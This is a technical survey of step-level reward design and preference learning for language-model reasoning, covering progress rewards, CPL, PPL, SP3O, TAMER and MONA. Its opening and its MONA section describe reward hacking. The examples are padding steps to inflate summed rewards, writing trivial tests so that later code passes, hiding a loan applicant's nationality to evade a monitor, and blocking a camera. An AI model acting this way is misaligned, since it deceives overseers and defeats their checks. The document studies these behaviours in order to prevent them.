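Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving a problem, and this chance rises to 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.9 over three steps. If training uses these three numbers as rewards, the total reward is 2.2, although no solution can be worth more than 1. The increases from each step are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.4, the total improvement in the model's chance.

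Now suppose the model adds two padding steps after the second step, such as restating the question and promising to be careful. Neither changes the chance of success, so each scores 0.7.

| How to combine the scores | Three steps | With two padding steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of chances | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Sum of gains | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest chance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product of chances | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Last chance | 0.9 | 0.9 |

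The padding adds 1.4 to the sum of chances and nothing to the sum of gains. With no limit on length, a model that maximises the sum of chances should keep padding forever. The sum of gains is safe because every value except the first and last cancels, which is also why potential-based shaping was safe for the treasure robot.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues reported that a model could collect high rewards from some learned reward models by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. Their remedies limited the total reward that a solution could collect. A validity score has the same weakness, since a step that only restates the question is valid.

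Adding up step scores can improve a model. Wang and colleagues gave a reward after each step and raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the competition problems. Rewarding only the final result with a learned model gave 81.8% and 31.3%. Their setup penalised the model for moving away from its starting point and capped sequences at 512 tokens, and both measures may have limited padding.

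In a more direct test, *Stop Summation* (Jie Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual rule, which credits a reasoning step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards, with one that credits it with the lowest of those scores. Training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum performed as well as methods that reward only checkable final answers, and took about 30% as many training steps.

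The minimum suits validity labels, since one invalid step can ruin a solution. It suits value labels less well, because the last value already takes all the earlier steps into account. A solution whose chances of success go 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 has a minimum of 0.6, so it ranks below one that stays at 0.65, even though the first is far more likely to succeed.

The rule for combining step scores seems to matter much less when choosing between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps' errors are independent. They picked the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and got 78.2% right using the product and 77.6% using the lowest step score, a difference of three problems. The product slightly favours shorter solutions. But the solutions already existed, so the model that wrote them could not have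 learned to exploit the rule.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of success. They measure this change as the step's advantage, $A^\mu(s,a)$, under the model that completes the solutions, which they call the *prover*, $\mu$. The model in training is the *base policy*, $\pi$.

Some researchers dispute that step labels should measure validity at all. They argue that the goal of training is a correct answer, and that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one.

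Setlur and colleagues argue against using values directly with an example from beam search, a method that extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a strong prefix, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker prefix. Ranking by value keeps the first and discards the second, because the score mixes the quality of the step with the quality of what came before. That is the right choice if the search is about to end. But they argue that a search with limited room should also explore partial solutions that are improving, so they combine value with progress, the change in the chance of success that a step produces.

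The choice of prover can make progress labels useless. A prover that almost always succeeds, like the unrestricted optimal solver discussed earlier, does so after both good steps and blunders, so its success rate barely distinguishes them. A prover that almost always fails has the same problem because it fails after both. The hard label's formula shows what happens between these extremes. Suppose the base policy succeeds 10% of the time from a sound step and 2% from a flawed one, and the prover is the base policy with several attempts and a perfect judge.

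| Attempts | Success after the sound step | Success after the flawed step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Setlur and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Provers that took the best of several attempts improved the base policy most, provided the number of attempts wasn't too large. A prover weaker than the base policy could also improve it, as long as the prover distinguished the base policy's good steps from its bad ones and its ratings broadly matched the base policy's.

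The effect of rewarding gains also depends on how training uses them. Standard training credits each step with the total reward from that step to the end of the solution. With gains as the reward, that total is the final result (1 or 0) minus the prover's chance of success before the step. This chance is the same whatever step the model writes next, so on average subtracting it doesn't affect what the model learns. Using the gains this way is therefore equivalent, on average, to rewarding only the final answer, whichever prover is used.

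Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step with its own gain only:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s,a)$$

The first term is the base policy's chance of success after the step, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term, which comes from the prover. If the prover is the base policy itself, the second term adds no training signal beyond the first. With a different prover, the guarantee from shaping no longer applies, so a step could receive credit for helping the prover even if it makes the base policy less likely to succeed. To avoid this, steps that help the prover must generally help the base policy too.

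In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, beam search with progress scores was over 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as generating complete solutions and ranking them with a model trained on final answers. The two methods differ in both the score and the search method, so the gains can't be attributed to the score alone. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by over 6% compared with rewarding final results alone, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. All the labels in these experiments came from sampled completions.

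Progress labels take many completions to estimate well. With eight completions and a true success rate near 0.5, the standard error of one estimated success rate is about 0.18. A gain is the difference between two such estimates, and if they are independent, its standard error is 0.25, which would be larger than the gain from most single steps. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200 completions at each point. Setlur and colleagues train a model to predict the gains, which can average out some of this noise across similar steps.

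Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, need only to rank two candidate steps that follow the same prefix. They score each step by how much it changes the logarithm of the chance of success. The prefix's chance cancels, so comparing scores is the same as comparing values. The logarithm makes ratios matter instead of differences, so going from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. They keep a pair only if the scores differ by more than 0.4, so one candidate must be about 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the other. A small model usually completes the solutions, and in their tests this estimated the chance of success about as accurately as using a larger one. For the hardest problems, where the small model lags far behind, the model in training completes its own solutions.

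A dataset can also use the same label for both value and progress. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains models to write software tests, labels a step by progress, comparing its success rate with that of the prefix before it. That comparison isn't available for a first step or after a prefix that never succeeded, so it labels those steps by value, as positive if their own success rate is at least 0.5.

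### How often the labels disagree

Researchers who check automatic labels by hand usually report agreement of 80% to 90%. The 86% agreement reported for Math-Shepherd came from 160 steps of grade-school mathematics. For the software tests, people inspected 450 labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. They could see the existing labels, which may have made them less likely to correct them.

Overall agreement can hide the cases that matter here. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses step labels from a language model, QwQ-32B, to train a model that searches documents, reasons about them and answers questions. The research team labelled 50 trajectories themselves and agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's labels. An audit with a frontier model then measured agreement for each type of step using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

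| Type of step | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 0.82 |
| Search | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 0.12 |

The two models agreed least about the unfinished reasoning. For these reasoning steps, the question was whether the text added new useful information, which is close to asking about progress. The paper calls this inherently subjective. But reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, and kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all the labels are the same.

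In the largest comparison of label sources, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhenru Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained process reward models on rollout labels, on labels from a language-model judge and on human labels. Rollout labels generally gave the worst results. According to the team, this is because a completer can reach the right answer from a wrong step or fail from a correct one, so its success rate doesn't reliably show whether the step is correct. They proposed keeping only the solutions for which rollouts and a language-model judge agree on where the error is.

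This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose rollout labels beat PRM800K on competition mathematics. They attributed the result to having four times as much data and to using solutions that resembled those of the models they tested. But the two studies also used different tests. Wang and colleagues used the reward model to choose the best of many solutions and checked only the final answer, which suits a score that predicts final answers. The Qwen team also tested whether the models could find the first error. They argue that choosing the best of many solutions overrates reward models that give high scores to bad reasoning with a correct answer. In many existing process reward models, a large share of the lowest scores fell on the final step, which suggests that the scores mostly reflected the answer.

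A rollout label measures validity poorly but is a reasonable measure of one solver's chance of success, and a human validity label may be a weak predictor of whether a particular model will finish. Neither result therefore makes one kind of label correct.

### Judging the same step after seeing what followed

If a judgement of an unfinished sequence includes a forecast, it should change as the judge sees more of the continuation. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language-based models as judges. No people took part, so the results can't show how human annotators judge.

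The task was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The judges assessed whether each of 2,849 actions from 167 recorded trajectories had contributed usefully to the goal. At first they saw only the trajectory up to and including the action. Liu and colleagues then added the game's immediate response, then a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of the remaining trajectory.

JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Showing it the immediate response moved actions by an average of 1.95 places in its ranking of each trajectory's actions, and showing it the full trajectory moved them by 3.30 places. Trajectories averaged about 17 actions, and shuffling 17 actions at random would move each by about 5.6 places. Hindsight therefore changed JEV's ranking substantially, though some of the movement could come from small changes between actions with nearly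 equal scores. The other judges' rankings also shifted.

In one trajectory, the goal was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the mug away cold, took it out, heated it and put it back.

| Action | Seen up to the action | With the immediate response | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
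| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Put the heated mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Without access to later steps, JEV gave a high score to the premature move and low scores to the trips that made success possible. The second look around obviously repeated the first, so judging it required no forecast, and its score hardly changed with hindsight. Even with hindsight, putting the cold mug away, a detour that the agent had to undo, still scored higher than going to the microwave.

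The wording of the question also mattered. Liu and colleagues asked the judges a second question, about value, which was how probable it was that the agent would complete the task after the action. They compared answers to the value and contribution questions on 462 trajectories that included both actions that completed a subgoal and actions that did nothing. With the full trajectory visible, JEV scored the useful actions only 0.05 higher than the useless ones on the value question, but 0.36 higher on the contribution question. Someone who already knows how a task ended will give almost the same answer to the value question at every step.

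They then used JEV's scores to train a small language model on the game. They added each score to the credit for the corresponding action, alongside the usual reward for success. The table shows how often the trained model completed its tasks.

| Question for JEV | Seen up to the action | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 69.3% |
| Did the action help? | 78.3% | 82.9% |

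Training on final results alone gave 72.8%, a figure Liu and colleagues took from an earlier paper. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the best combination was again to show the full trajectory and ask whether the action helped. It scored 71.4%, compared with 66.6% to 68.3% for the other combinations and 56.8% for final results alone. Liu and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times but don't report repeating the training, so the smaller gaps may be noise. When JEV could see only the past, the two questions worked about equally well.

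## Training objectives that account for the continuation

A developer who suspects that annotators judge unfinished reasoning by how they expect it to continue can keep the labels and change how the model is trained on them. Researchers have tried three strategies, which differ in what they fit to the labels and in whose continuation of the reasoning they assume.

| Strategy | What people supply | What training produces | Continuation assumed |
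|---|---|---|---|
| Fit reward and value together | Choices between segments | A reward function and a separate forecast | The one the annotator believes in |
| Learn a policy directly | Choices between segments | A policy | An optimal policy's or the behaviour policy's |
| Optimise one step at a time | Ratings of single actions | A policy that seeks the best next rating | None, because the rating already includes it |

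Most of the results come from simulated labels. Human labels appear in one small test of direct policy learning and in the early work on one-step optimisation.

### Fitting the goal and the forecast together

The Alignment Theorem describes what complete knowledge of someone's preferences would reveal. To learn from a limited number of inconsistent choices, Marklund and Van Roy score each segment by its bootstrapped return:

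$$S_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_{t \in \sigma} r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + V_\theta(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward function, $V_\theta$ is the value function, $s_{\text{end}}$ is the state where the segment ends, and $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in both functions. Training adjusts them to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \text{logistic}\left(S_\theta(\sigma_{\text{chosen}}) - S_\theta(\sigma_{\text{rejected}})\right)$$

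The only change from standard reward learning is the value term.

The logistic formula lets the learner infer the size of a preference from how often people choose each segment, so short segments are enough. In principle, the method could work without the formula as long as people chose the better segment more than half the time, but the learner would then need many answers to each pair and some very long segments.

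Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 5 by 5 cells with two simulated people. Both want a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, so that corner has a reward of 1 and every other cell has 0. Both expect the robot to move closer to the corner 90% of the time and otherwise to stay put. But one believes the walls are solid, while the other believes the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The second person values all four corners highly, because wrapping around puts each of them at most two steps from the goal.

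Two simulated people chose between two short random walks at a time, based on bootstrapped return. To make learning harder, Marklund and Van Roy removed pairs whose walks ended in the same cell. The two people made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the root mean squared error to 0.1, with the learned rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

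An error of 0.1 isn't especially small here. Guessing 0 for every cell would give an error of only 0.2, since the guess is wrong about just one cell in 25. But the robot can stay in any cell, so the best long-run plan is to go to the cell with the highest reward and stay there. A rough reward function is good enough if it gives the right corner the highest reward.

Labelling would take a long time for such a small problem. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported, one person would need about 13 to 21 hours to teach the system 25 rewards and 25 values. A neural network might need fewer labels per state because it can generalise between similar states, whereas the simulation used a separate number for each cell.

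Learning slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied the first person's value function by 2, 4 or 8. A large difference in value makes differences in reward hard to detect from people's choices. If one segment leads by 1 point in value, an additional lead of 1 point in reward raises its share of choices from 73% to 88%, and a few dozen answers would probably be enough to detect the change. If it leads by 8 points in value, the same point of reward raises its share from 99.97% to 99.99%, and detecting the change would take tens of thousands of answers.

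Pairs that end in the same state avoid this problem because the values cancel. Using only these pairs sped up learning, and the benefit grew with the size of the value function.

Both simulated people chose exactly as the fitted formula assumes, and neither changed their mind about the walls. The simulation shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work with real annotators.

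### Learning a policy without a reward function

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret formula and remove the reward function altogether. Their method, CPL, relies on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

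where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. An unlikely action has a very negative log-probability, so it earns a larger bonus. The best policy under this objective takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{\left(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)\right)/\alpha}$$

The expression in brackets is the optimal advantage. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

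For example, suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 1. The best policy takes them 73% and 27% of the time. The advantages are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.31 and −1.31. They differ by 1, just as the action values do.

The regret formula scores a segment by its summed advantages, so CPL can replace each advantage with a log-probability:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

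Training adjusts $\pi$ until this formula predicts the recorded choices. Suppose the current policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in the other segment 0.5 and 0.1. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. Training would raise this chance further by making the actions in the preferred segment more likely and those in the other segment less likely.

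This substitution also removes the unknown constant that can make an agent avoid its goal. The log-probabilities can't all shift by the same amount, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if people choose by regret with logistic noise and supply unlimited labels.

When labels are limited, many policies fit them equally well, including some that favour actions that don't appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the losing segment's score by a number between 0 and 1. Making both segments more likely then lowers the loss slightly, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data.

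CPL assumes that the annotator judges every action as if optimal behaviour will follow. In the earlier example with prefixes P and Q, an annotator who expects a weak solver prefers the tidy calculation, P. CPL treats this preference as evidence that an optimal solver would be more likely to write P, and trains the model to favour P. This builds the annotator's forecast into the policy, as acting greedily on a learned advantage does.

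Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way to train language models on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It is a special case of CPL in which each reply is treated as a single action and both replies start from the same prompt.

#### How CPL performed

The main tests used six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. A program labelled 64-step segments by regret, which it estimated from an agent that had mastered the tasks. The labels therefore followed the formula that CPL assumes.

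With 10,000 comparisons and direct readings of the robot's state, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. Its main competitor was P-IQL, which fits a reward function by partial return and then trains a policy on it. With camera images and 10,000 comparisons, the two were about equal on most tasks. CPL beat P-IQL on four image-based tasks and tied on one only when every pair among 2,500 segments was labelled, which took about 3.1 million comparisons. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast as P-IQL and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

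CPL's gains probably come from its simpler training. CPL and P-IQL both received regret-based labels, and Hejna and colleagues expected P-IQL to do well on them, because using an advantage as a reward preserves the best policy. The results therefore don't show that regret describes people better than partial return does.

They also ran a small test with human labels on simulated walking and hopping robots. The table compares CPL with P-IQL and with the Preference Transformer, a method from the researchers who published the labels. Higher scores are better.

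| Robot and data | Human labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert driving data | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replayed training data | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert driving data | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replayed training data | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the second dataset's labels may not follow the regret formula, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. The test is also indirect, because a few hundred labels were too few for CPL. The researchers first trained a model to predict people's choices between whole segments, then used its predictions to label much more data.

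### Recording who produced the data

CPL gives an action the same score whoever took it. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that this causes errors when the data come from agents of different ability. Their method, PPL, stores each segment together with its behaviour policy $\mu$ and scores an action by

$$Q^\mu(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

CPL uses $Q^*$ where PPL uses $Q^\mu$, so PPL assumes that the annotator expects the agent in the segment to keep acting as it has, mistakes included. Cho and colleagues call the negative of this score "regret", but unlike the regret in the delivery study, it also counts mistakes that the agent would make later.

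Suppose taking a mountain road earns an expert driver 20 points and a novice none, while taking a valley road earns either driver 10. An annotator knows who is driving but sees only the first bend of each journey.

| Driver and road | CPL's score | PPL's score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, mountain | 0 | 0 |
| Novice, mountain | 0 | −20 |
| Either driver, valley | −10 | −10 |

The annotator prefers the mountain road when the expert drives both segments and the valley road when the novice does. Under CPL, these choices contradict each other, so the learned policy is a compromise between the two roads. Cho and colleagues call this problem "likelihood mismatch", because the learner attributes a difference between drivers to randomness in the environment. Under PPL, both choices fit a single optimal policy that takes the mountain road.

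To train a policy on this score, they prove that the value lost by following $\mu$ depends only on how far $\mu$ departs from the optimal policy later on:

$$Q^\mu(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha\left[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \bar D(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*; s,a)\right]$$

The first term is the same as in CPL. The second, $\bar D$, is a discounted sum of the KL divergences between the two policies over the states that $\mu$ is expected to visit after the action. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Training on a comparison therefore makes the preferred actions more likely and moves the learner towards the policy that produced the preferred segment and away from the policy that produced the other one.

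Calculating $\bar D$ exactly requires running the behaviour policy forward from every step. PPL instead looks a fixed number of steps ahead within the stored segment, and with zero steps it reduces to CPL. This shortcut loses much of the idea, because the look-ahead contains no information about what happened after the segment. The behaviour policy's probabilities also become constants in the score, which can change the strength of a comparison's push on the learner but not its direction.

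Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six robot-arm tasks, again with regret-based labels from a program. Some datasets came from one policy with a 50% success rate, and others also included data from a policy with a 20% success rate. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks.

| Dataset | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, every pair labelled | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
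| One policy, one comparison per segment | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Two policies, every pair labelled | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Two policies, one comparison per segment | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. It beat P-IQL in only 14, so Cho and colleagues' claim that it "consistently outperforms" the other methods is too strong. However, PPL used only about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL.

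CPL's results are more puzzling, because it beat P-IQL on five of six tasks in Hejna and colleagues' comparison but in only one of these 24, where on average it also did worse than imitating the preferred segments. Cho and colleagues say their labels may be noisier because they skipped a step that improves the regret estimates. If so, CPL may be sensitive to label noise even when a program generates the labels using CPL's own assumption.

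The best evidence that recording the behaviour policy helps comes from a version of PPL that lacks this record and instead assumes each segment came from a policy certain to take exactly the actions shown. It did slightly worse than full PPL on data from one policy and much worse on data from two policies. Developers who generate their own data can usually save the policy easily. Kim and colleagues have since adapted the approach to language models.

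### Forecasting the agent on the screen

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also assume that annotators forecast the behaviour policy. They score a segment of $L$ steps by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1} \hat Q^\mu(s_L,a_L)$$

where $\hat Q^\mu$ is the annotator's estimate of how much the agent will earn from the last action onwards. This is a bootstrapped return. Assmus and colleagues place it between partial return and regret, because it includes the future but requires no knowledge of optimal behaviour. Annotators need only predict how the agent they are watching will do, and watching it may help them.

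In SP3O, many evaluators compare each pair of segments, and the method estimates the gap between the two from the share who prefer each one. If 73% prefer the first segment, the logistic formula gives it a lead of about one point. Training then makes the actions in the first segment more likely, in proportion to that lead. The method never fits a reward or value function.

The segments may start in different states, so one can win just because it started in a better state. This luck averages out over many random pairs. Assmus and colleagues prove that segments give the same direction of improvement as full trajectories, provided the forecasts are accurate and the segments come from the policy being trained.

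When forecasts can be wrong by up to $\nu$, the length of a segment matters. If evaluators can watch $N$ steps in total, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Longer segments reduce the weight of the forecast but leave fewer segments to average over. With a discount factor of 0.99, the forecast error keeps 96% of its weight after 5 steps and 61% after 50. Over the same range, the first term of the bound, which grows as the number of segments falls, roughly triples. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the number of steps that the evaluators could watch. Text is usually modelled without discounting, in which case the bound is infinite and longer segments don't reduce the forecast's weight.

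Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that learn from whole trajectories, on three simulated robots. For each robot, SP3O beat all three methods in the longest episodes with at least one of the three segment lengths tested. Choosing the best length afterwards favours SP3O somewhat. SP3O had a bigger advantage because the simulated evaluators didn't forecast anything. Instead, the program filled in $\hat Q^\mu$ with rewards from later in the same recorded run. The researchers equalised the number of steps shown to the evaluators, but SP3O's labels also contained information from steps outside the segments.

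The method needs far more feedback than people could provide. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50 steps, each policy update uses about 900 pairs and 50 answers per pair, or 4.5 million answers over 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using rules or AI judges instead of people.

They also trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using SP3O, P3O (the method SP3O extends) and an online version of DPO. SP3O compared single sentences, while the other two compared whole continuations. SP3O did better than DPO and about as well as P3O. When the continuations were longer, SP3O reduced toxicity faster and the other two reduced it more slowly. The experiment supports giving feedback on short units of text, but it doesn't test whether modelling the continuation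 helps, because a toxicity classifier scored each sentence regardless of what followed.

### Treating the judgement as complete

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, took a simpler approach, well before the delivery study that Knox later led. A person watches an agent and rewards or punishes its behaviour as it goes. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the feedback as −1, 0 or 1. A model $\hat h(s,a)$ learns to predict it by reducing the error

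$$\delta_t = H_t - \hat h(s_t,a_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the feedback the person gave. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up future feedback, so its discount factor is effectively zero.

A trainer's feedback may already account for what happens after an action. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains that a trainer has some idea of an action's long-term effects, so the feedback indicates whether the action is good in the long run. The feedback also arrives almost immediately, whereas an environment's reward may come much later. But people misjudge things and get tired.

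TAMER has worked with feedback from real people. Knox and Stone (2010) report in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* that human feedback could greatly reduce the experience an agent needs to learn a good policy. This result shows that the ratings were useful, but it doesn't show how far ahead the trainers were looking.

A later version, VI-TAMER, sets the discount factor close to 1. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it learns a value function from the predicted feedback in order to maximize the total feedback. This suits feedback that rates only the current step. If trainers' ratings already account for future steps, adding them up counts those steps more than once.

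#### MONA's reason for looking only one step ahead

TAMER optimises one step at a time to make learning easier, while Farquhar and colleagues do so for safety. They are concerned about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return from an undesired strategy whose steps achieve little separately. For example, an early step might weaken the evaluation of a later one.

In one of the test environments for MONA, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It receives reward for correct tests and for code that passes them. Suppose correct tests earn 1 point whether they are trivial or thorough, and the later code earns 1 point on trivial tests but an average of 0.5 on thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests, because they lead to a total of 2 points rather than 1.5. MONA ignores the later points when it trains the first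 step. If an overseer adds 0.2 points of approval for trivial tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, thorough tests score 1.8 and trivial tests 1.2, so MONA favours thorough tests.

| Environment | What the agent does | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Writes tests, then code | Writes correct tests that are trivial to pass |
| Loan applications | Rewrites an application, then accepts or rejects it | Hides the applicant's nationality in the text to evade a monitor |
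| Grid with a camera | Moves blocks to score | Blocks the camera, then scores twice |

The first two environments have two steps and use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The third allows longer sequences but uses much simpler agents. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning produced the hack and MONA avoided it. On the programming task, the ordinary agent earned high reward in training but scored poorly on high-quality tests the researchers had held back. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did much better on those tests.

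Better foresight from the overseer improved the trained policy, but even noisy foresight could work well. However, the overseer's approval must not depend on what the agent's action actually led to. When it did, multi-step hacks could return even though the agent optimised only one step.

This rule excludes rollout labels, which are based on how completions turned out. It also excludes the labels that trained the best model in Liu and colleagues' household game, which came from a judge that had seen the full trajectory. MONA gives up that hindsight because an agent that earns approval for results has a reason to manipulate them.

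Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, gains nothing from controlling states or rewards after its current step. It therefore has no reason to set up later rewards through a plan that the overseer doesn't understand. It can still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current step, so MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks such as flattery. A model may also still pursue a scheme that it learned elsewhere.

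How much MONA prevents depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response that it can react to. A long solution written without interruption is therefore one step, so the overseer has to evaluate all of it at once.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent learns only from plans whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a move by AlphaGo, a Go program, against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained the agent not to play it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged the risks from existing systems too limited to justify accepting this drawback, and recommended studying MONA for more capable ones.

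### How the strategies compare

| Method | Feedback needed | Effect of an annotator's false beliefs | Evidence from human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint fitting | About 15,000 comparisons for 25 cells | Can still recover the goal if the beliefs stay fixed | None |
| CPL | 10,000 or more comparisons in the main tests | Enter the policy | Mixed results from 100 to 500 labels |
| PPL | Comparisons and a record of the behaviour policy | Enter the policy | None |
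| SP3O | Millions of answers during training | Bias training, less so with long segments and discounting | None |
| TAMER | Ratings during behaviour | Enter the policy | Successful training by people |
| MONA | Approval for each step, without hindsight | Enter the policy | None in the three test environments |

The feedback figures indicate how much each method needs in practice, but they come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods by efficiency. CPL and joint fitting can reuse stored comparisons, whereas SP3O needs new ones each time the policy changes.

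Joint fitting is the only strategy designed to recover a goal from someone with false beliefs, though it has the least evidence of working in practice. If an annotator wrongly believes that the treasure grid wraps around, a robot trained with CPL, TAMER or MONA would learn to head towards the wrong edge. This is a serious weakness if developers want the robot to exceed the annotator's skill, but in MONA it follows from the decision to limit the agent to what the overseer understands.

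Joint fitting is hard to apply to unfinished written reasoning because no two prefixes end in the same state. Direct policy learning is easier, since a language model already computes the log-probabilities that CPL and PPL need, but any mistake in how annotators expect the reasoning to continue then directly affects what the model learns to write.

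## Regret-based preference optimisation for language models

Kim and colleagues' method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), adapts PPL to language models, applying direct policy learning to written reasoning. They also make the most explicit case that preference training misreads people's judgements of unfinished reasoning. But they trained RePO on complete answers labelled by programs, so their experiments are better evidence about the training method than about how people judge.

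### Imagined endings and missed alternatives

According to Kim and colleagues, people judge partial reasoning *prospectively*, by anticipating how it will continue, and *counterfactually*, by comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. In one of their examples, the problem is to find how many dozen eggs Alice will eat in four weeks if she eats three every morning. A first step that works out 21 eggs a week has earned no reward yet, but a reader can anticipate the next steps, to 84 eggs and then 7 dozen.

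Kim and colleagues give two versions of the counterfactual half of the claim. On their poster, they compare an action's reward with what other actions would have earned. Action A earned 2 points when 3 were available, and action B earned 1 point when the alternatives offered 0. A has the higher reward, but B has no regret, and they say that people pick B. In the paper, they compare the outcome of a choice with other outcomes the same choice could have had. They say that people prefer the decision that would have turned out well under most circumstances, even if it happened to earn less.

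Neither version includes data from annotators. The poster's version also can't reverse the ranking of two answers to the same question, because both writers had the same alternatives at the start.

The formal set-up fits the prospective half of the claim poorly. Kim and colleagues assume that annotators receive complete solutions and then state preferences between partial ones, so annotators who have read the endings don't need to imagine them.

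### DPO in brief

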